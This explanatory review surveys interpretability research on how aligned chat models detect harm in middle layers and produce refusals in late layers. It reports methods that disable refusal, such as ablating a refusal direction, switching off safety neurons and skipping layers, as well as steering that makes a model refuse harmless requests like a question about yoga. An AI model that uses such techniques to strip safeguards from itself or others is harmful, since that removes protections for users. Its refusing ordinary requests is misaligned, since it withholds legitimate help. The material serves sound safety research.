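# The safety subnetwork in aligned language models: mid-layer harm signals and late-layer refusal verdicts

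## What a safety subnetwork is claimed to be

A chat model is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Most chat models also refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. They learn this behavior in training rather than from a rule written by a programmer, and it is encoded somewhere among billions of numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs, have spent several years trying to locate it. One proposal is that a limited set of internal components, called the safety subnetwork, produces refusal in two stages. Components in the middle of the network form a signal of how harmful the request is, and components near the end turn that signal into a refusal.

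*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason to care about the safety subnetwork. When a model answers a harmful request, a benchmark can record the failure but cannot show whether the network failed to detect the harm or detected it and then failed to refuse.

### The parts of the network

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7b-chat, the Meta model on which this line of research began, has 32 layers. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. A layer changes this vector only by adding the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer. Each layer has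 many attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP processes the vector at each position separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this additive view standard, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum. If one leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation, the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$ is

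$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{k,r} + m_k\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{k,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier it is to come next.

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can search for a subnetwork by removing or replacing a single term and watching how the output changes. The terms are not independent, though. A head in layer 20 reads a stream that nineteen earlier layers have written to, so removing an early term changes many later ones. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. A signal that forms in layer 12 will therefore often still be readable in layer 30, which complicates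 any claim about where the signal is located.

Software wraps the user's message in a chat template, fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. Attention runs only from later positions to earlier ones, so the whole request is available at the template's last token. The first word of the answer also comes from there, which makes this token, the decision position, a natural place to measure. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, the decision could fall anywhere along the reasoning. For this reason, Weng and colleagues measure just before the first visible word of the answer, after any reasoning has ended.

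Refusal comes from post-training. After training on large amounts of text, a base model can continue text but does not refuse consistently. Developers then train it on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, after which it obeys ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Post-training may not build all of this from nothing. Across 18 pairs of base and post-trained models, Weng and colleagues found that harm was already readable in the base models, while the MLPs' push towards refusal was stronger after post-training in every pair. *SafeEvo* (2026) goes further and hypothesises that a separable set of refusal components exists before safety training starts.

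### Three propositions

The claim bundles together three propositions, and any one of them could fail while the others stood.

**The middle layers carry a graded harm signal.** A harm signal is information in the activations (the vectors inside the running network) that separates harmful from harmless requests, and it is graded because it comes in degrees. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. In *SafeDepth* (2026), for example, harmfulness was readable at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeLayer, which compares the model's internal representations of harmful and ordinary queries layer by layer and finds a band of middle layers where the two begin to separate.

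The proposition would be weakened if the signal first became readable in late layers, or if it were just as readable in the earliest layers, where a classifier may be detecting little more than alarming vocabulary. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) provides some evidence against the proposition. It trained safety classifiers on several layers of each model, starting from layer 4 in the Qwen models, and performance within a model varied by only about three percentage points. Such small variation is hard to reconcile with a signal that forms in the middle layers. Performance also rose with depth in the instruction-tuned Qwen2-1.5B (a rank correlation of 0.93), but this is not a serious problem, because a signal that forms in the middle persists in later layers. The claim that the signal is graded could fail separately, if the signal were equally strong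 for a mildly dubious request and an extremely harmful one.

**The late layers carry the refusal verdict.** The verdict is the state that makes the model's next words a refusal rather than an answer. This claim is informative only if the late layers produce the verdict instead of passing along one that earlier layers settled, since the last layer of any model must contain the verdict when the first word is computed from it at the decision position. It would count against the claim if no change to the late layers could affect whether the model refuses, or if the late components only chose the wording.

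*Perturbation Probing* (2026) found components of this second sort in Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. They are 50 neurons (single units inside the MLPs) in the last fifth of the network. Switching them off changed the format of the response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts but produced almost no harmful compliance. These neurons are where a verdict would be expected, but they affect which refusal template appears, not whether the model refuses. Researchers who tracked only the score of a typical refusal word could easily have mistaken them for the verdict.

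Other work locates refusal mainly in earlier layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights between models and found, in two model families, that refusal transferred mostly with the MLPs, with layers 8 to 11 repeatedly ranking highest. *Tripwire* (2026) selected 2,500 safety neurons in each of three models; in the two Llama models they were densest around layers 12 to 16 and sparser towards the end. Both results are compatible with a late-layer refusal verdict. *Localizing Safety Alignment* acknowledges that a transplant shows where a model stores something, not how it computes with it. A block of layers that supplied only the harm signal might produce the same transplant result.

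**A limited set of components is causally responsible.** This claim justifies the word "subnetwork". *SafeEvo* calls a sparse subset of components that can express refusal in isolation a "refusal circuit". *SafeSeek* (2026) makes about the strongest claim of this kind. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it isolates a circuit with 0.32% of the attention heads (about three heads) and 1.38% of the MLP neurons, and reports that harmful requests succeeded against this circuit 0.0% of the time. A circuit that refused everything or could no longer write coherent text would score the same, so this figure needs a matching one for harmless requests.

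Several findings would count against a limited set: a random set of the same size doing equally well, refusal surviving the set's removal, or new prompts turning up different components. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested whether the components changed with the prompts in six models. It drew five random samples, each with 80% of its 51 prompt pairs, and identified the top heads and neurons separately for each sample. The overlap between the resulting sets (shared members divided by all members) ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 for heads and from 0.72 to 0.91 for neurons. This is some evidence that the set is stable, but any two samples share about four fifths of their prompts, so much of the agreement is to be expected. Prompts written by somebody else would be a harder test.

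### Present, used, necessary, sufficient

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing four claims: that some layer contains information about harm, that the model uses this information, that a component is necessary for refusal, and that a component is sufficient for refusal.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with tasks in which a linguistic property was of no use to the model, yet probes still recovered it reliably. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to form hypotheses, and consider it a misuse to conclude from a probe that the model relies on what the probe found.

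To show that a model uses a signal, an experimenter has to change something and see the behaviour change with it. *SafeDepth* studies a method that runs or skips individual layers for each token. In its examples, the layer-16 probe marks a request as clearly harmful, but whether the model refuses depends on whether one later layer runs. Skipping a later layer turned refusal into compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer turned compliance into refusal in one. These seven cases can't establish how common this is, but they show that a readable harm signal does not guarantee refusal.

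The standard ways to test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour are ablation, which removes or neutralises the component's output, and activation patching, which replaces that output with the one the component gave on a matched prompt. Suppose a model refuses one prompt and answers another. If copying a component's output from the refused run into the answered run causes a refusal, the component is sufficient. If copying in the opposite direction makes the refusal disappear, it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not equivalent, and use logic gates to explain why. If either A or B can trigger refusal and both are active, inserting A alone produces refusal, but removing A alone changes nothing because B is still active. If refusal requires both A and B, removing either one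 prevents refusal, but inserting only one does not produce it.

Real networks contain both arrangements. They also contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then compensate for part of the loss, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. If a model still refuses after a component is ablated, that is therefore weak evidence that the component played no part in refusal.

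"Sufficient" also has two meanings here, and papers do not always specify which one they use. In a patching experiment, a component is sufficient if inserting its output triggers refusal in an otherwise intact model, where every later layer can still contribute. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition for circuits, which requires the circuit to reproduce the behaviour while everything outside it is held at reference values. *SafeSeek* claims sufficiency in this stricter sense. A handful of heads can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

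Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. If this holds for refusal too, the third proposition is unlikely to be true in its strictest form. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard for weaker forms. Patching must restore the behaviour, ablation must destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit must preserve it, and the effect must carry over to examples not used in the search.

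### From a 2023 blog post to a name

The two-stage idea goes back at least to December 2023, when Andy Arditi and Oscar Balcells Obeso posted *Refusal mechanisms*, an account of some first experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object, so that a bomb and a pie differed in little besides their harmfulness. As a measure of refusal they took, at the final token position,

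$$\text{refusal score} = \text{logit}(\textit{Sorry}) - \text{logit}(\textit{Sure})$$

and this cleanly separated the two sets. They then patched the residual stream from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and one position at a time.

Patching had large effects in two regions, both expected. Patching early layers at the object's own position in effect turns the pie into a bomb, and patching late layers at the last position replaces the output. Patching layers 5 to 15 at the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn also changed the score, which was unexpected because this template token has nothing to do with pies or bombs. With that position patched at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie but still described the request as one about pies, so the patch had transferred the harm signal without the topic.

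Most of the effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Six of the model's 1,024 heads passed the experimenters' threshold. Patching those six produced a half-refusal, in which the model cheerfully offered help but warned about illegal ingredients. Doubling their contribution produced an outright refusal. Arditi told a reader that on harmful prompts they had also tried ablating the six heads, and patching in their outputs from harmless prompts, and the model still refused strongly. He concluded that the heads were sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must trigger it too. This fits the OR gate described earlier, and the heads are sufficient only in the loose sense. Both adding the heads' average signal to the residual stream and subtracting it did affect refusal, which led to the later work on a single refusal direction, *Refusal in Language Models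 Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

The post hypothesized that early layers represent the task, early-to-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature from it, and middle-to-late layers combine the two to produce the output. A commenter expected refusal to come from adding up several features, including harmfulness, and guessed from a sudden jump in one of the graphs that this happened around layer 21, a few layers after the harmfulness feature. The comment already described the two-stage picture, but its evidence was one graph, for one model and one kind of request, and the post called its own results preliminary. However, four of the heads turned up again under every other prompt template the pair tried.

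The name is more recent. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, an October 2025 study of reasoning models, referred to "a specific safety subnetwork" and concluded that refusal components encode the strength of safety checking in the middle layers and its outcome in later ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, an August 2026 study of a multilingual model, describes a similar division in its title. It found a weak harm signal in the middle layers and a far larger change in the late layers that accompanied refusal and pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

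## The harm signal in the middle layers

Most of the evidence for a harm signal comes from linear probes. In most models tested, these probes best separate harmful from harmless requests at a layer between a third and three quarters of the way through the model. Probes can partly separate the requests much earlier, though, and they rely partly on how a request is worded rather than how harmful it is. Researchers have done little to test whether the signal grows with the severity of the harm.

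### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, a researcher collects prompts and labels each one harmful (1) or harmless (0). The researcher runs every prompt through the model and records the activation vector $x$ at one layer and one token position, usually the last. The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and converts the total into a probability:

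$$s = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score and $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is close to the labels, without changing the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts not used in training. Weng and colleagues, for example, used JailbreakBench, a benchmark that pairs 100 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar sentence structure. They fitted a separate probe for each layer of each model, training on 70 pairs and testing on the other 30.

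Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, and that training had produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Four test prompts might then come out like this:

| Prompt | Activation $x$ | Score $s$ | Probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Harmful B | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Harmless C | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Harmless D | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |

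If the probe flags every prompt with a score above zero, it gets three of the four right and wrongly flags D. The usual measure, AUC (also called AUROC), needs no threshold. It is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above C but below D, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score dropped by 3, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the probe would classify all four prompts as harmless and its accuracy would fall to 50%. If every score tripled, neither the AUC nor the accuracy would change, but the probability for A would rise from 0.88 to 0.998. So a probe can rank prompts well and still have a useless threshold, and its probabilities can become much more extreme without it ranking or classifying prompts any better.

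Repeating the procedure at each layer gives a layer curve, which shows where in the network the label is easiest to read. The top of such a curve needs some care. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, converts AUC into the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in units of their spread:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

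where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.90 then corresponds to a distance of about 1.8 and an AUC of 0.99 to about 3.3. A curve that looks flat near its ceiling can therefore hide a large change in how far apart the groups are.

### Perfect scores on meaningless labels

High probe accuracy can also be uninformative. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open models, using 24 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government and 24 matched controls. Probes separated the two sets with 100% accuracy in every model, at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, probes for food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music also reached 100% at every layer, and probes trained on randomly shuffled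 labels did so from layer 3 onwards.

A probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights and an offset, but 48 prompts impose only 48 conditions on them, so some setting of the weights will reproduce almost any labelling, including a random one. Frank measured these accuracies on the same prompts used to train the probes, so the result was close to guaranteed.

Testing on held-out prompts removes the problem. With shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out prompts fell to chance, about 50%, while the true labels gave 73–100% across eight models. Frank also applied a stricter test, leave-one-category-out validation, which excludes a whole topic from training. With an ordinary random split, questions about Tibet can appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe could succeed by learning the individual topics. Probes trained on five of the six sensitive topics classified the sixth with an average accuracy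 of 94–100%, which suggests that the models encode something general about political sensitivity.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the held-out topics had only two to eight prompts each and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Averaging over a band of layers fixed in advance made little difference for six of the models, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% in Phi-4-mini. Frank also tested political sensitivity rather than harm, though the same arithmetic applies to harm probes with small training sets. Weng and colleagues ran a shuffled-label control on six reasoning models, and it stayed near chance.

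### Harm or the wording of harm

Shuffling the labels can expose a probe that has memorised its training prompts, but not one that has learned a real difference between the two sets that is unrelated to harm. A probe could, for example, be detecting wording, because benchmarks of harmful prompts tend to consist of blunt instructions full of alarming words, while the harmless prompts in these experiments often come from other sources.

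In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models to separate harmful benchmarks from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly above 95%. The probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 31% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% on AdvBench, two harmful benchmarks they had not been trained on.

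Some of this collapse could come from a misplaced threshold, as when every score in the example above dropped by 3. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them can't distinguish a bad threshold from a bad ranking. A third test set, of ordinary instructions, helps with this. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of them but only 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts, which a misplaced threshold can't explain.

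To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently been relying heavily on how a request was phrased. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40–80% of a set of safe questions that contain them, such as how to kill a Python process.

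Three of the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was safe, so information about harm must still be available somewhere in the network. But a probe trained on an easy contrast tends to learn whatever cue separates the two sets, and phrasing alone can separate them.

Tests with harder contrasts give more favourable results. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, and tested each probe on a type of prompt it had not seen. In four base models, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about harm beyond the words themselves.

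Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark containing requests that sound harmful but that automated moderation judged safe, as well as requests it judged toxic. Tsatsos's probes scored 0.67–0.84 there, against 0.64 for the text classifier, and in Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the safe requests that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of the moderation system's labels may be wrong, but the much higher rate of false alarms on these requests suggests that the probes partly respond to how dangerous a request sounds.

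*Hard negatives* are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on two chat models using English prompts, then tested them in other languages. With hard negatives, the harm signal was less readable in languages with less training text, a weakness that did not appear with easy negatives. Weng and colleagues' matched pairs are a fairly demanding test in this respect because the harmful and harmless prompts share their sentence structure, but the training and test pairs come from the same benchmark.

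### Where harm becomes readable

A probe on the residual stream shows what information has accumulated by a given layer, but not which component added it. Weng and colleagues therefore trained separate probes on the update that each attention module adds to the stream and on the update that each MLP adds. Averaged over layers, harm was easier to read from the attention updates in all 36 models they tested, both base and post-trained. The gap was largest in the early layers and narrowed with depth.

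An update can contain information about harm that the stream already had. The researchers therefore also measured how much each update improved a probe on the stream itself. For the attention module in layer $\ell$, this separability gain is

$$\delta^{A}_\ell = \text{AUC}[x_\ell + a_\ell] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell]$$

where $x_\ell$ is the stream entering the layer and $a_\ell$ is the attention update. The gain for an MLP compares the stream before and after its own update in the same way. Attention produced positive gains, mostly in early layers. The MLPs' gains were around zero or slightly negative, even though their updates contained readable information about harm.

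The architecture partly explains this result. In a chat model, the token at the decision position is the same for every prompt, so its starting vector contains nothing about the request and a probe on it would score 0.5. Only attention can bring in information about the request from other positions, so some early attention layer must show a gain. The more informative finding is that attention updates remain easier to read than MLP updates on average across the network, which the architecture does not explain.

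For a later experiment, Weng and colleagues selected a window of attention layers in each of eight chat models. They kept the layers whose AUC was within one standard error of the best layer's, grouped neighbouring ones, and chose the group with the largest total AUC above chance. Layer numbers in the table start at zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Selected layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
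| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–13 | 35–42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18–23 | 44–56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18–21 | 51–60% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 25–28 | 53–60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 36–39 | 61–66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18–19 | 67–70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 42–48 | 67–76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 38–39 | 97–100% |

Seven of the eight windows are in the middle layers, loosely defined. The exception is Qwen3-14B, whose window is the last two layers, although Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same generation, has its window near the centre. The selection rule favours long runs of good layers, so a window may not contain the single best layer.

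The best layer also depends on the choice of prompts. Tsatsos selected it eight times for each model, leaving out a different group of prompt types each time. The choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 27 to layer 45 in Qwen2.5-14B, even though any two selections shared most of their training prompts. A finding that harm "peaks at layer 18" in some model may therefore depend as much on the prompts as on the model.

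The curve is similar when probes classify a whole episode of an AI agent's work. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained probes on agent trajectories, which are records of a model's messages and tool calls. Some of these trajectories contain an unsafe step. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. In Qwen3-4B, the score rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36, and was still 79.0 at the last layer. One would expect such a small drop if the late layers mostly preserve what earlier ones wrote. Jiao and Anderson suggest that intermediate layers hold more abstract meaning, which later layers convert back into the words of an answer.

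Their work also casts doubt on a single harm signal. They compared openly harmful content with unsafe tool use, where an action is dangerous only because of the tool it calls or what the user authorised. In up to 98% of matched tool-use pairs, the unsafe member scored higher along a direction in the activations. The ranking fell to near chance when they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, so the direction was not just responding to the edit. The directions for the two kinds of harm were almost perpendicular through most layers, and each ranked pairs of the other kind less accurately. A layer curve for "harm" may therefore average over several signals that may peak at different layers. The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of trajectory. When Jiao and Anderson left each of their six benchmarks out of training in turn, average macro-F1 on Qwen3-4B fell from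 80.7 to 62.6.

Other work agrees only partly on the location. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) probed fine-tuned models for harmful behaviour rather than harmful requests, and found that AUC peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly towards the end. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that posts about self-harm were most readable at 93–97% of network depth, in all four models and on both datasets. That study did not rescale the activations before training its probes, which may favour late layers because activations usually grow with depth and the standard penalty on large weights constrains a probe less when its inputs are larger. It also used posts to classify, not requests that a model might refuse. Still, its consistent result across models shows that harmful content is not always most readable in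 the middle layers.

Hoffend (2025), a student who tested Llama-3.1-70B, also found a late peak, without using a probe. For each benign prompt, Hoffend wrote a harmless paraphrase and a harmful variant without obvious trigger words, then measured how much further the variant's activations were from the original's than the paraphrase's were. For plain harmful requests, this extra distance grew until layers 75 to 77 of 80. The distance can come from any difference between the prompts, including topic and detail, or from the model preparing a different answer. The late peak could therefore reflect the refusal verdict as much as the harm signal.

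Harm is usually easiest to detect in the middle layers, with real exceptions, but it first appears earlier. Wang and colleagues compared layers directly in three models. Probes on the first layer reached 94–98% accuracy on familiar datasets, and probes on the middle layer exceeded 99%. On the unfamiliar AdvBench prompts, accuracy was 23–33% in the first layer and 32–46% in the middle layer. The last layer was better than the middle in Llama-3.1-8B and slightly worse in the other two models. All of these AdvBench scores are bad, but the middle layer still gained 8 to 14 points over the first where vocabulary helped least, which is what one would expect if the middle layers add information beyond the words themselves.

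### Whether the signal is graded

A probe's score estimates how likely a prompt is to belong to the harmful class, not how severe the harm would be, because the labels record only class membership. A blunt request for help with shoplifting could easily score higher than a delicately worded request for help with a mass poisoning, even though the poisoning would be far worse. Papers on refusal often refer to the strength of the harm signal, which readers could mistake for severity.

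The size of the score also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. For the same activations, a weaker penalty on large weights generally gives larger scores and more extreme probabilities, much like tripling the scores in the example. Weng and colleagues put their scores on a common scale within each model before averaging them over layers, and note that zero on that scale is not a threshold for refusal.

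Tsatsos's results give a reason not to treat the probe's scores as a measure of severity. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores. If the scores measured severity, most of the OR-Bench prompts would have to be milder than nearly all of the XSTest ones. That is possible, since nobody rated the prompts for severity, but the simpler explanation is that the OR-Bench prompts are less similar to the probe's training prompts.

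Other evidence suggests that the signal depends on context as well as keywords. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, traced political sensitivity through Qwen3-8B, where the signal forms at layers 15 and 16. At layer 16, the same keyword produced a low score in a tourist's question about Tiananmen Square and a high score in a question about the events of 1989.

But a high score did not determine the model's response, and for some borderline prompts Frank found that no single score threshold predicted it. In several models, probes could recognise sensitive topics left out of their training with 91–100% accuracy. Yet when Qwen3-8B was given eight prompts on each of 15 sensitive topics, it consistently refused only those about Tiananmen Square. It refused one prompt about Falun Gong and none on the other 13 topics. The amount of signal needed for a refusal also differs by topic. When Frank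 artificially strengthened the signal, 75% of the prompts about Xinjiang eventually drew refusals, but those about Hong Kong never did.

The closest evidence that the harm signal itself is graded by severity is a comparison of averages by Weng and colleagues. Safe XSTest prompts that a model wrongly refused had higher average harm scores than safe prompts it answered, and lower ones than plainly harmful requests. We would expect this order from a graded signal, but also from a classifier that is unsure about ambiguous prompts, so the comparison can't show whether the scores reflect severity or confidence.

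A better test would use requests that people had rated separately for severity and ambiguity, with topic and phrasing held as constant as possible. If a probe trained only on clear-cut cases gave higher scores to more severe requests of equal ambiguity, the signal would be graded by severity. Frank's censorship work nearly had the materials for a political version of this test. It included prompts written at four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative, but Frank used them to test the models' behaviour and trained the probes on a different set.

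## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate directions

Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a probe that appears to detect harm could be detecting that the model is about to refuse. The two-stage account requires the harm signal and the refusal verdict to be distinguishable inside the network. Most of the evidence comes from directions in the residual stream, which researchers can estimate from a few dozen prompts and then add or remove to see how the model's behaviour changes. Harm and refusal appear to have different directions, although the best-known test of this has replicated only in part. It is harder to tell whether refusal itself has one direction or many, because many directions can act on the same decision.

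### Adding and removing a direction

To obtain a mean-difference direction, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averages the activations of each group at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat r$ is the same arrow shortened to length 1. The projection $\hat r \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along that arrow. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and directional ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

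$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha r, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose again that each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 5) and a harmless average of (2, 1). Then $r$ = (3, 4), its length is 5, and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with the activation (6, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Ablation subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose projection is zero. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ moves a prompt from the harmless average (2, 1) to the harmful average (5, 5) and raises its projection from 2 to 7.

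Ablation sets the projection to zero, but harmless prompts in this example have an average projection of 2. Ablation therefore doesn't reproduce the model's state after a harmless prompt, and it can produce activations that rarely occur with ordinary prompts.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, $\hat r \cdot \hat s$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 is low but can still be well above chance.

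### The single refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues applied these tools to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. They then kept the single candidate direction that most affected refusal on separate validation prompts while changing little else.

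The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction throughout the network made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and, in a loose sense, sufficient for refusal, because ablating it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. They chose each direction partly for having both effects, so the experiment shows that such a direction exists in each model, but not that any average difference between harmful and harmless prompts would have the same effects.

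Later work found that whether the direction counts as necessary for refusal depends on the model and on how the experimenter removes it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the ablation on three newer models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the direction from the activations at only one layer of OLMo-3 raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from an answer to a refusal and 17 changed the other way.

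The name is also questionable. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts used to compute the original directions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so those directions could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

### Two token positions

Separating harm from refusal requires prompts where one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models at two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the decision position, which follows the template's closing markers. They chose these positions because refusal turned out to depend heavily on the template tokens between them, even though the model has the complete request at both.

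Zhao and colleagues first located two clusters of activations at each position, one for harmful requests the model refused and one for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which cluster the mismatched prompts were closer to:

| Prompt | At the last instruction token | At the decision position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to harmful, refused | Closer to harmless, answered |
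| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless, answered | Closer to harmful, refused |

Activations at the last instruction token grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the decision position grouped by whether the model then refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for neighbouring tokens. The last instruction token was the only one where both harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

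The clusters alone can't show whether recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate. The decision position may also encode harm, and the model may have answered some harmful requests because it had misjudged them by then. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection and turned to steering. They computed a harm direction from the clusters at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the decision position. Their conference slides report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama-2. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found an overlap near zero in the multilingual model Sarvam-30B.

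Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals did not show what each direction represented. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion task". After the user's request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction that represents harm should make the model answer "Certainly", while adding one that pushes it towards refusal wording should make it answer "No".

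For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer unchanged. A request about making a bomb is a better test because the model normally answered "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues show that this answer changed to "No" both when they subtracted the harm direction and when they added the refusal direction. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

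The contrast depends partly on the wording of the question. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". The author replied that a model steered towards refusal could then sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something close to "No".

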